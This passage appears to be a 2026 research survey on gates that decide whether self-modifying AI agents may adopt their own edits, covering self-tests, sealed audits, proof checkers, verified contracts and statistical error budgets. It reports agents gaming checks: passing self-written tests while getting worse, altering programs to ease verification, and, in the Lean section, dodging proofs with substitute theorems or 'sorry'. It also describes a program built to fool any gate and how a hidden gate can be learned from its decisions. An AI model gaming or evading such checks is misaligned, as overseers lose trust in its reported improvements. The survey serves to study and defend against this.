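Some models never found a useful strategy but wrote tests that their programs passed anyway. Others found one and later overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-tests passed almost every time. This can happen without cheating. For example, tests that never include repeated actions can accurately measure performance under the wrong conditions.

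The unprotected loop accepted every new version, so the damage can be measured by how far each run's final score fell below its best. In a comparison of four models on Breakout, runs finished with an average score of 7.7, down 6.9 points, or nearly half, from their best.

Stricter rules for the self-written tests didn't help much. One rule let the model strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required each program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of six models finished with lower scores on Breakout than they had without protection. Neither rule compared the new program with the one it would replace.

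*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, provides similar evidence from ordinary programming. When an agent's last self-test passed, its code passed the hidden tests in only 52.7 per cent of stages, and in 24.5 per cent if the previous stage had failed. Among attempts at the same task and stage, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9 per cent of the time after a passing self-test and 47.9 per cent after a failing one, so the self-test was barely informative.

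Guo and colleagues also give a limit on what a gate can do with evidence like this. Let α be the share of harmless edits that the gate rejects, and β the share of harmful edits that it accepts. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of edit. It is the largest difference, over everything the gate could observe, between the probability of an observation after a harmless edit and after a harmful one. Suppose the only evidence is whether the self-tests pass, and that they pass for 95 per cent of harmless edits and 90 per cent of harmful ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.95. A gate that accepts every edit that passes has error rates of 0.05 and 0.90. Moving the threshold can only exchange one error for the other, so a better gate needs better evidence.

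### The sealed audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, which is unrelated to a self-training method of the same name. The model keeps its own tests for debugging, but a fixed program outside its control decides whether to install the new version. This program runs an audit in which both versions play hidden games, separate from those used for the final measurement. If the current version scores b and the candidate scores c, the candidate passes when

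c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

Here δ and ρ set a small allowance for noise. If the candidate fails, SEAL restores the old program and tests. The model receives only the gate's decision to accept or reject its proposal.

On Breakout, all six models finished with higher average scores under SEAL than without protection. Some of this improvement could have come from making more proposals, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which four models each made the same number of proposals under both conditions.

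| Gate | Average final score | Average loss from best version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The model's own tests, restoring the old version after a failure | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the improvement, 6.2 of the 7.7 points, came with a gate that used only the model's own tests. The ability to reject an edit and revert it therefore seems to have mattered more here than keeping the audit outside the model's control. The larger comparison is more favourable to SEAL, because the self-test gate beat no protection for only two of the five models that completed it, though the number of proposals was not equal. The case for an external audit is reasonable, but these results don't establish how much it adds.

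Keeping the audit scores secret may also help. When the researchers revealed them after rejections, five of the six models did worse than under SEAL and the sixth did equally well. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, though that model's three runs under SEAL varied widely. In games other than Breakout, SEAL improved the final score in nine of 12 combinations of model and game, made no difference in two and slightly lowered it in one.

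A sealed audit can still accept a worse version. In one run, SEAL accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered performance in the final measurement from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 candidates, which prevented further decline but left the bad edit in place. The allowance for noise, ρ, could also let small losses accumulate, because SEAL compares each candidate only with the current version. If ρ were 5 per cent, ten successive edits could each lose 5 per cent and still pass, reducing performance by about 40 per cent in total.

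### A proof checker the agent cannot edit

Software can check a mathematical proof exactly, whereas a game score is only a sample of how a program plays. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this exact checking for an agent that writes proofs in Lean. Like a hyperagent, the agent can edit the code that makes its edits.

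The system consists of a workspace that the agent can rewrite and a runtime that it can't. The workspace holds the prompts, the tools, the steps for finding a proof and the code that proposes changes. The runtime runs Lean, calculates scores and manages the benchmark. The first agent was deliberately simple. It wrote one proof, had Lean check it once and made no attempt to fix errors.

Each new version must pass a code check, which confirms that it runs and returns answers in the expected form. Passing only lets it attempt the benchmark. For each task, the runtime combines the agent's proof with the original theorem statement and has Lean check the result. The runtime ignores anything the agent reports about its own success.

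An agent could try to get around the check without proving anything. It might return text that defines an easier theorem in place of the original, so the runtime rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands. It also rejects "sorry" and "admit", which make Lean accept a proof with a gap in it. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change to its own files. The code for all these precautions is part of the trusted core, along with Lean.

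The precautions also restrict legitimate changes. One agent built an index for looking up existing theorems, but the index had to start another program, which the runtime forbids. The resulting error crashed nearly every task, and the agent's score fell to the level of the first version. The agent's descendant removed the index.

### A benchmark that changes with the agent

Li and colleagues make the benchmark harder as the agents improve. If every task is too hard, nearly all agents fail and their scores are little help in choosing which one to build on, but agents soon solve all the tasks if they are too easy. The benchmark always has 76 tasks. At first these were 27 simple lemmas, 46 problems from the competition benchmark miniF2F and three from PutnamBench, a harder collection. The first agent solved 28 of the 76.

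After each generation, the runtime updates the benchmark if the best agent has solved more than 30 per cent of it:

1. It retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved.
2. If the best agent solves at least 70 per cent of the tasks at a retired task's level, the replacement comes from the next level. Otherwise it comes from the same level.
3. Each replacement counts as unsolved until agents attempt it, so the agent's success rate at that level falls and the benchmark doesn't get harder too quickly.

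The agents' results influence which tasks come next, but the agents can't change these rules or what counts as a proof.

Raw scores from different generations are no longer comparable, so the runtime retests the best agent on the new benchmark. If its score drops from 40 to 32 per cent, the runtime multiplies later scores by 40/32, or 1.25. These factors accumulate, and by generation 15 the multiplier was 3.17.

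The adjusted scores don't seem very reliable. The best agent of generation 9 had an adjusted score of 0.68 (a raw score of 0.329 times a multiplier of 2.07), almost the same as the 0.69 of an agent from generation 2. But on 244 miniF2F problems held out from the search, the later agent solved 11.9 per cent and the earlier one 38.9 per cent. The later agent also did slightly worse than the first version, which solved 12.7 per cent.

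The best agent, from generation 15, solved 45.1 per cent of the held-out problems. A second run used the original 76 tasks throughout, and its best agent solved 32.0 per cent. This suggests that harder tasks helped, but there was only one run of each kind. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the run with the changing benchmark and only two from the other, so the first run had more chances of a high result. Since no version judged its own proofs, the experiment doesn't measure how much the fixed checker contributed.

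Most of the successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried to repair it. Many also checked that the theorems they cited existed. Very long repair loops failed, and an agent allowed 20 to 25 attempts solved only three of 76 tasks. Some agents tried to split a theorem into smaller lemmas, but they often couldn't put the lemmas back together, and partial proofs received no credit. Goedel-Architect, a proof agent designed by people, solves 99.2 per cent of miniF2F's test problems, though it uses a different language model.

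### A contract around each model call

Lean checks each proof only after the agent has written it. One can also prove in advance that an agent's outputs will meet certain conditions on every valid input, even though the language model inside it is unpredictable. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by placing ordinary code around each call to the model.

A planning model writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Every model call in the program needs a contract, which has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. The call then works as follows:

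1. The program builds a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. A checker tests the output against the postcondition and returns it if it passes.
3. If it fails, the program tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The experiments allowed five.
4. If every attempt fails, the program runs a fallback, ordinary code that Dafny has already proved to satisfy the contract.

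The call returns either an output that passed the check or one from the fallback, so the contract always holds. With θ for the model's weights, Φ for the precondition and Ψ for the postcondition, the guarantee is that for every θ and every input x,

Φ(x) → Ψ(x, f_θ(x))

For example, suppose a program has $500 for a two-day trip and uses a model to plan each day's purchases. When $r remains, the contract requires r to be at least 0 and the plan's total cost to be between 0 and r. The model's first plan for day one costs $530, so the checker rejects it and the program sends the model an error message that the total exceeds $500. The next plan costs $290, and the checker accepts it. If all five plans had been too expensive, the fallback would have returned an empty shopping list, which satisfies the contract because it costs nothing.

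Dafny can now verify the whole program against the hard specification that the trip never costs more than $500. Let s₁ and s₂ be the costs of the two days. The program passes 500 − s₁ to the second call. The first contract guarantees that s₁ is at most 500, so the amount left is at least 0, as the second contract requires. The second contract guarantees that s₂ is at most 500 − s₁, so s₁ + s₂ is at most 500. The proof does not use the model's weights. If the program gave each call the full $500, verification would fail, because the two contracts would allow a total of $1,000.

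### What training can still change

Training can change the weights freely because the proof covers every setting of them, but it can't change the contracts, the fallbacks or the order of the steps. The planning model can write a new program with different contracts, but that program must pass verification against the same hard specification before training begins. Training rewards success at the task. It also rewards outputs that meet the contract, so that the program needs the fallback less often.

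Banerjee and colleagues tested this on several kinds of task. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent adds annotations that help Dafny verify an existing program. The hard specification requires the output to be valid Dafny and to leave the rest of the program unchanged, because earlier agents sometimes altered the program to make it easier to verify. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service requests, and each action must follow company policy. In GSM-Symbolic, it writes a formula for a mathematics word problem, and the formula must be well formed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the percentage of violations in brackets.

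| Task | Model alone | Earlier specialised method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | – | 66.0 (0) |

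The proof predicts the zeros. The better performance is more surprising, since one might expect constraints to reduce it. Banerjee and colleagues argue that ruling out shortcuts forces the planning model to find better strategies. Some of the tests were small, though. The airline-task percentages correspond to 38 conversations, so the difference between 44.7 and 52.6 per cent is three conversations.

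Of these tasks, only GSM-Symbolic involved training the language model. Training raised accuracy from 53.2 to 66.0 per cent, with no violations before or after. Training only to satisfy the contracts raised it to 55.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers. In a separate test, which involved finding formulas that fit noisy data, the system trained small neural networks instead. It found a verified program for 33 of the 35 problems.

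An agent can satisfy its contract without doing its job. The fallback supplied the final output in 2.1 per cent of GSM-Symbolic tasks and 21.6 per cent of airline tasks. On its own, it would have solved only 5.4 per cent of the airline tasks, so a customer whose request ends in the fallback is unlikely to get much help.

The guarantee also relies on parts that nobody proved correct in this work, including the contracts and axioms for library functions and the software that translates Dafny into Python before the agent runs. The specification doesn't limit how much computing the agent uses, so an agent that never overspends on a trip could still make too many model calls while planning it.

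### What the specification leaves out

In the travel example, a plan to spend the whole $500 on hats satisfies the contract. Someone could add a rule about hats, but stating everything that makes a trip worth taking would be hard. SEVerA's design also favours contracts that are much weaker than the goal, because each contract needs a fallback that always satisfies it. For the annotation tasks, the fallback returns the original program, which is valid and unchanged. If the contract required the program to pass verification, the fallback would have to solve the whole task. Passing verification therefore counts only towards the reward and is not guaranteed.

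Tests written for another purpose can also miss a lot. *Small but Mighty* (2026), a study of tests for agents that edit their own harness, found that a repository's existing tests rejected only 25.3 per cent of edits that changed the code's behaviour. People had written those tests before the agent existed, without its edits in mind. Test suites generated to check such edits more than doubled that rate.

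A gate can also fail to measure what its designers intended. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to judge whether a set of training examples is diverse enough. In the configuration in use, the judge's verdict did not depend on how unevenly the examples were distributed, and no error appeared. The paper recommends removing the property that a gate is supposed to measure and checking that the gate's score changes. This test is easy to run and would catch a gate that has stopped working even if nobody has tampered with it.

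More generally, an agent may learn to exploit the gate. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that for any automated gate that always reaches a decision, there is a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it as an improvement and well if the gate rejects it. Hiding the gate makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. An agent can also gradually learn how a hidden gate behaves from its decisions, even if each decision reveals only one bit, as with SEAL.

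A time limit on the tests blocks this construction, because a program that has to run the whole gate first can't finish in time. But the gate then measures only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues show how this can mislead it over several updates. For example, suppose there are four tasks:

| Version | Solves in time | Solves too slowly | Fails | Score with time limit | Score without time limit |
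|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gate accepts both updates because each raises the score under the time limit, but the number of tasks the system can solve falls from four to two. No version tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this case.

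### When the check itself needs to improve

A fixed proof checker suits mathematics because the rules for a valid proof don't need to change as the agent improves. Elsewhere, a fixed check can hold a system back. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes between finding acceptable solutions more efficiently and widening the range of tasks whose solutions the checker can accept. In 36,864 paired runs of a program-repair agent, showing the agent why its earlier attempts failed reduced the number of checks it needed but did not widen that range. Changing the agent's permissions let it solve a task that no program could have solved under the old rules.

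A fixed gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, also misses some real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many if there is no limit on how long programs can run. Since a system can't certify its own soundness, people have to approve a stronger gate before the system can use it.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lets the evaluators evolve too, but keeps them fixed during each stage of the search so that scores within a stage are comparable. On two coding benchmarks, agents that evolved this way outperformed a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The method also applies to writing papers, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. But without an independent standard, it is harder to tell whether a higher score means a better paper or a more lenient evaluator.

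Many tasks have no exact checker. *Veritas* (2026), a study of generating checks for agents' work, gives the example of a customer service agent that makes a promise in conversation. A database can show what actions the agent took, but not what it promised. Another model could read the conversation to identify the promise, but it might misunderstand. For coding agents, the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends combining independent evidence where possible, such as regression tests, security checks and human review. This helps only if the checks miss different errors. Several tests written by the same model could easily share the mistaken assumption that produced the faulty code.

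## Statistical guarantees for repeated self-modification

Even a test that measures the right thing sometimes passes a useless change by luck, and the risk of this happening at least once grows as a system proposes more changes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes that make no difference, and the gate tests each one independently with a 5 per cent chance of accepting it by mistake. The chance of rejecting all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the chance of accepting at least one is about 99.4 per cent.

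The usual solution is to set an error budget, a limit on the probability of any false acceptance during the whole run, and divide it among the tests. With a budget of 5 per cent and 100 tests, each test gets 0.05 per cent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the total risk stays within 5 per cent even if the tests affect each other. The drawback is that this requires more test tasks.

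### How many test tasks a gate needs

Suppose the gate runs the current version and the candidate on the same n tasks and scores each result between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores on a task is then between −1 and 1. Let μ be the true average difference over all tasks of this kind. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the observed average of n independent differences exceeds μ by t or more:

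P(observed average ≥ μ + t) ≤ e^(−nt²/2)

For a useless or harmful change, μ is at most 0. If the gate requires an observed gain of at least 0.05, it accepts such a change with a probability of at most e^(−n × 0.05²/2). Setting this equal to the permitted error rate α and solving for n gives

n = 2 ln(1/α)/0.05² = 800 ln(1/α)

When α is 5 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 3.0 and the gate needs about 2,400 tasks. When α is 100 times smaller, at 0.05 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 7.6 and the gate needs about 6,100 tasks, only about 2.5 times as many.

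These numbers limit only the risk of false acceptances. A change with a true gain of exactly 0.05 would pass about half the time. To accept it at least 95 per cent of the time without raising that risk, the gate would need a lower threshold and more tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would need about 9,600 tasks for a 5 per cent risk of false acceptance, or 16,100 for a 0.05 per cent risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its strongest agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. With 200 tasks, the gate would have to require an observed gain of 0.17 even for a 5 per cent risk.

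Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every difference is −1 or 1. In practice, two versions of an agent often agree on most tasks, so a bound that uses the observed variance can require fewer tasks. If the versions disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, the empirical Bernstein inequality reduces the number of tasks needed from 6,100 to about 2,300.

### The statistical Gödel machine

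*SGM* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) proposes a Gödel machine that requires statistical evidence of improvement instead of a proof. Any program can generate candidate changes. A quick screening test selects the promising ones, and those that pass a confirmation test on new data are adopted. Only confirmation tests use up the error budget.

In a later revision of the paper, the kth confirmation test gets the budget divided by k(k + 1). The shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on never add up to more than 1, so nobody has to know in advance how many changes the system will propose. With a budget of 5 per cent and an observed gain of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives these sample sizes:

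| Confirmation test | Permitted error | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2,950 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 6,160 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 9,770 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 13,450 |

Instead of this inequality, the gate can use e-values, which let it check the evidence during a test and stop early. The e-value test works like a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each task, where X is the difference in score and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the expected wealth never grows, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate therefore accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which takes at least 17 wins at λ = 0.2.

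The size of the bet, λ, affects whether the test can detect a small improvement. A candidate that wins 55 tasks and loses 45 ends with a wealth of 0.99, so the test makes no progress towards accepting a real gain of 0.10. With λ = 0.1, the same results would give a wealth of 1.65.

The 2025 version carried wealth over from one candidate to the next, so evidence for a good change could help a later bad one pass. The revised version gives each confirmation test its own evidence and share of the budget. It also corrects some results. The first version reported a certified gain of 5.51 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, but the gain over 30 matched pairs was 1.54 points. Wu and colleagues no longer count their results on CIFAR-10 and a simulated lunar lander as certified improvements.

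### What the error budget bought in trials

The revised paper tests the gate on a numerical task where the true score of every configuration was known. A system that adopted changes after screening alone made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the statistical gate, the system made no false acceptances and its final score was slightly higher, at 77.7 per cent compared with 75.8, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that ran every confirmation test at the 5 per cent level, instead of dividing an error budget among the tests, also made no false acceptances and needed slightly fewer evaluations.

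Dividing the budget made more difference in simulations with 40 proposals per run, where it reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95 per cent to 0.15–0.20 per cent. But at least 98.7 per cent of this reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were changes with no effect. The stricter gate also missed more real improvements, and the final scores were lower. This trade-off may not be worthwhile for a system that can easily undo a useless change. The budget is more valuable when a false acceptance could do lasting damage.

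Wu and colleagues also ran a short loop on a real image classifier. In the first round, the system chose a lower learning rate that had raised accuracy on development images by 11.7 points. The gate then drew 25,000 images at random from a separate pool. The candidate alone classified 3,941 of them correctly, and its parent alone 954, so the gate accepted the change. In the second round, a further cut in the learning rate had raised development accuracy by 0.43 points, but the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the rejected candidate was 0.04 points more accurate than its parent.

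Each confirmation took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. Confirmation would take much longer for a coding agent, which may need many model calls for a single test task.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a gate of this kind eventually stops accepting changes if it never collects more evidence per test. Suppose the evidence in one test is never more than C times as likely under a real improvement as it is by chance. A test that accepts a change by chance with probability α then accepts any candidate, however good, with probability at most Cα. The values of α add up to at most the error budget, so the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. The system can avoid this by using increasingly large tests. Resetting the budget would also allow more acceptances, but would void the original guarantee.

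### When the same tasks are used again

With 6,100 new tasks for each of 100 tests, a system would need about 610,000 tasks. Reusing one set would take fewer, but Hoeffding's inequality requires the tasks to be independent of the candidate. An agent that has seen the test could store the answers to tasks it used to fail. If those tasks made up 5 per cent of the set, its score would rise by 0.05 without any improvement on other tasks. Dividing the error budget or adding more tasks does not solve this if the agent can see all the tasks.

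Limiting what the agent learns from each test reduces the number of tasks needed. If the agent never sees the tasks and learns only whether the gate accepted its proposal, as in the sealed audit described earlier, its next proposal can depend on the test only through earlier yes-or-no answers. Over 100 rounds, these answers allow fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ different comparisons between a candidate and a current version. Dividing the 5 per cent budget among all of them raises ln(1/α) to about 72.3, so about 58,000 tasks are enough for all 100 rounds, less than a tenth of the number needed with new tasks each time.

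A more general approach is to allow for every version the agent could ever reach, so that the guarantee holds however the agent uses the test. There may be infinitely many versions, but many give the same answers on any particular set of tasks, and the guarantee depends on how many different sets of answers are possible.

### VC dimension and the limit on reachable versions

VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Take the rules "answer yes if x is at least k", with one rule for each number k. These can label the point 3 either way, since k = 2 gives yes and k = 4 gives no. But they can't label two points in every way, because no rule in the family answers yes at a smaller number and no at a larger one. The family therefore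 has a VC dimension of 1, although it contains infinitely many rules. Rules that answer yes between two limits have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in any way but can't produce yes, no, yes on three points in order.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) apply this measure to agents that can change their own family of rules, in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*). Under a strong kind of learning guarantee, a fixed number of examples is enough for a given accuracy and confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all rules the agent could come to use, through any sequence of permitted changes, has a finite VC dimension.

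The theorem in the first version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each family separately, which isn't enough. Consider an agent that holds one lookup table at a time. Each table is a family with a single rule, so its VC dimension is 0, but if the agent can replace its table with any other, the reachable tables together can label any number of points in every way. The revised theorem instead limits the VC dimension of all the reachable families combined.

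The proof has two directions:

- **Finite VC dimension is enough.** If the collection has VC dimension K, it can label n points in at most (n + 1)^K ways, far fewer than 2ⁿ when n is large. An argument much like dividing an error budget then shows that, with high probability, the measured error of every rule is close to its true error. With failure probability δ, the difference is at most about c√((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for some constant c. This covers whichever rule the agent ends up with. If that rule has the lowest measured error in the agent's current family, its true error is close to the best in that family.
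- **Infinite VC dimension is too much.** For any number of examples m, there are 2m points that the collection can label in every way. Let the data come equally often from these points, with labels set by coin tosses. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the rest. It will be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, although some reachable rule labels every point correctly. So no number m is enough for every distribution.

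An agent can cross this limit while following a rule that looks sensible. In the model used by Wang and colleagues, the agent makes a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. If utility measures how well the agent fits the examples it has seen, storing those examples in a table provably raises utility. The proof is valid, but the agent may get worse on new examples.

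### A gate with a cap on capacity

Wang and colleagues propose a gate called Two-Gate, which has two conditions. The candidate must stay within a fixed collection of rules whose VC dimension is at most K, and its error on validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any rule in the collection, and τ is the smallest true improvement designers want to accept.

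For example, if ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the old version's true error is at least 0.28 and the new one's is at most 0.27, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.01. Every accepted change does this, so an agent that starts with a true error of 0.40 and can't get below 0.10 can make at most 30 changes.

The agent can reuse the validation examples any number of times, because ε covers the whole collection at once. But designers must choose the collection, ε and τ before looking at these examples. Also, either the agent must be unable to change the gate, or any change to it must preserve the same limit on reachable rules.

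The first version of the paper included a small experiment in which an agent with 150 training examples could raise the degree of its polynomial model step by step, up to 30. With the gate, its final model was wrong on 35.0 per cent of test examples. The final model of an agent that accepted any increase that didn't worsen its fit to the training data was wrong on 40.9 per cent.

This is weak evidence for the cap on capacity. The cap was 31, which is the VC dimension of polynomials of degree 30 in one variable, so with a single input it would have excluded nothing. The validation test could account for the whole difference. With 60 validation examples and c = 1, the gate would have required the error to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible because an error rate can't exceed 1. The experiment set c to 0.1, which made ε about 0.075. But with 60 examples, the measured error of even a single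 fixed rule with an error rate near 0.35 would be off by more than ε about one time in five. The revised version leaves the experiments out.

### Large networks and worst-case bounds

Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet they often predict new data well. This suggests that bounds based on VC dimension are of little use for them. Wang and colleagues give a constant times W log W as an upper limit on the VC dimension of a common type of network with W weights. For a million weights and a constant of 1, the limit is about 14 million. The theorem would then require about 5.5 billion examples to keep measured and true error within 0.05 of each other, even with c = 1 and logarithmic factors ignored. The theorem still holds, but it covers every possible distribution, including ones with random labels, and real data may be much easier to learn from.

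The first version of the paper argues in response that risk accumulates. A single large network may generalise well, but an agent that expands its capacity hundreds of times could lose whatever made the first network generalise. This is plausible, and an agent that keeps making changes has more opportunities to fit noise. But the paper's evidence is the polynomial experiment, which used no neural networks and doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. The theorem doesn't show that real networks get worse as they grow, either.

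An acceptance gate can avoid much of the problem, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on capacity. A network with a billion weights needs no more test tasks than a polynomial does, as long as those tasks had no influence on the network. A cap on capacity is useful when designers want a guarantee before testing, or want to reuse a test without restricting what the agent learns from it. For large networks, using new tasks or a gate that reveals only its decision will usually be more practical than a cap.

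Wang and colleagues also consider limiting how much an agent trains instead of how large its model is. They bound the average gap between training error and true error using the sum of all step sizes, M, and the number of training examples, m. The bound was proportional to M/m in the first version and is proportional to (M/m)e^(βM) in the corrected one, where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For β = 1 and M = 10, the extra factor is about 22,000, so the bound is useful only for short training runs or very large datasets. The bound also requires step sizes that would stay the same if one training example were replaced with another, which rules out many schedules that an agent might tune from its own data.

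### Gains and losses when a harness changes

A VC bound is hard to apply to a harness, because a single edit can add almost any code. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what evidence a gate needs about each edit. After the agent fails at a task, it proposes edits to its harness. The goal is a higher average reward over all the tasks users bring, where each reward is between 0 and 1.

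An edit that fixes failures may also break something that worked. Cai and colleagues therefore split the change in average reward into two parts. Let Z be the current failure rate and L the contribution from tasks that the agent currently fails. Let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that it currently solves. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of tasks, and an edit lets it solve a quarter of those. L is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. If D is 0.10, the losses on other tasks are at most 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the overall gain is at least 0.04. If D were 0.20, the losses could be as much as 0.12, which is more than L, so the edit might make the agent worse overall. The same task can count partly as failed and partly as solved, because a language model's output varies.

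The validation rule is also called Two-Gate, but it has no cap on capacity. It estimates L, D and Z from sampled tasks. It requires L to be above one threshold and D below another, and the guaranteed gain must still be positive after allowing for errors in all three estimates. In the example, suppose both thresholds are 0.10 and the estimates of L, D and Z could be off by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. The guaranteed gain is then 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.61 × 0.12, or about 0.017.

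Cai and colleagues prove that these gains add up over repeated edits. If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to no more than the error budget, then with probability at least one minus that budget, the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. The steps don't have to be independent, but the agent needs new reference data after each accepted edit, because its failures have changed.

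### Why a good agent becomes harder to improve

This rule stops working once the agent is good enough. Suppose the agent solves 95 per cent of its tasks and the threshold for D is 0.05. Fixing every failure would gain 0.05, but the rule reserves 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for possible losses. If the estimation errors add up to more than the remaining 0.0025, no edit can pass.

Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the losses actually measured for the candidate instead of the largest losses allowed. An edit that breaks nothing can then pass even when the agent is already very good. But the remaining gains are small, so measuring them takes more evaluation runs. If u is the gap between the agent's average reward and a perfect one, any reliable procedure needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/u in the worst case. In the design that Cai and colleagues prove sufficient,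 both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task grow roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap multiplies the total number of runs by about 16. The number of runs actually needed in the worst case could grow at any rate between these two.

They also used DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, to test how often a gate rejects good edits. Three methods proposed 288 edits in total. In repeated runs on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet a target of L ≥ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.50, but only two had passed the gate's validation, which used 48 tasks in each of four settings. Further runs on one rejected edit supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on the separate tasks.

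The acceptance rate was therefore low because of a lack of evidence as well as poor proposals. But some of the edits that met the target may not have been improvements. With D as high as 0.50 and L = 0.05, the inequality guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90 per cent of its tasks.

### When users bring different tasks

The main guarantees assume that validation tasks come from the same distribution as users' tasks, and that this distribution stays fixed. If it drifts, Cai and colleagues subtract the total drift from the guaranteed improvement. In the earlier example, replacing 2 per cent of the tasks could lower the average reward by 0.02, which is more than the guaranteed gain of 0.017.

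The guarantee also applies only to an average, so an edit could improve that average while making the agent fail every request of some rare but important kind. Cai and colleagues describe conditions that protect particular groups of tasks, but a gate would need enough test data from each group to apply them.

An update to an agent can change the distribution of tasks it receives. If the agent gets better at writing code, users may start bringing it larger projects than the ones in its validation set. Cai and colleagues give a correction for this, but to approve an update with it, designers need a limit, before release, on how much users' requests will change.

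## Edited weights and machine-written training code

A gate that relies on tests can accept a change that nobody understands. People can sometimes work out afterwards what the change does, as they did with Lion, but only if they can read it and have the time. Nobody can read billions of weights and predict how a language model will answer. Code is easier to read, but a system can write more of it than reviewers have time to read. By 2026 researchers had reported a language model that edited its own weights, and Anthropic said that its Claude models were writing most of the company's code.

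### A session with its own weights

In their November preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let the language model Qwen3.5 edit its own weights. The main version has 27 billion weights, and anyone can download it. The researchers blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning and write it as Python code.

A session starts with a report on how the model did on a set of practice maths problems, including how many answers ran out of tokens. At each turn the model can then do one of three things:

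- run code that reads its weights or replaces some of them;
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both;
- read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

The model can run its own weights up to 20 times and code up to 200 times. The code can't use the network, load another model, or change the layers that turn text into numbers and back. It also can't multiply a whole block of weights by a constant, which would act like a change in how randomly the model picks its words. The original weights do all the reasoning during a session, so a bad edit can't impair the model that is making the edits.

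The main tool for judging an edit is a paired test. Both versions answer the same m problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. For each problem, let d be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. The test reports the average of d and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved that average:

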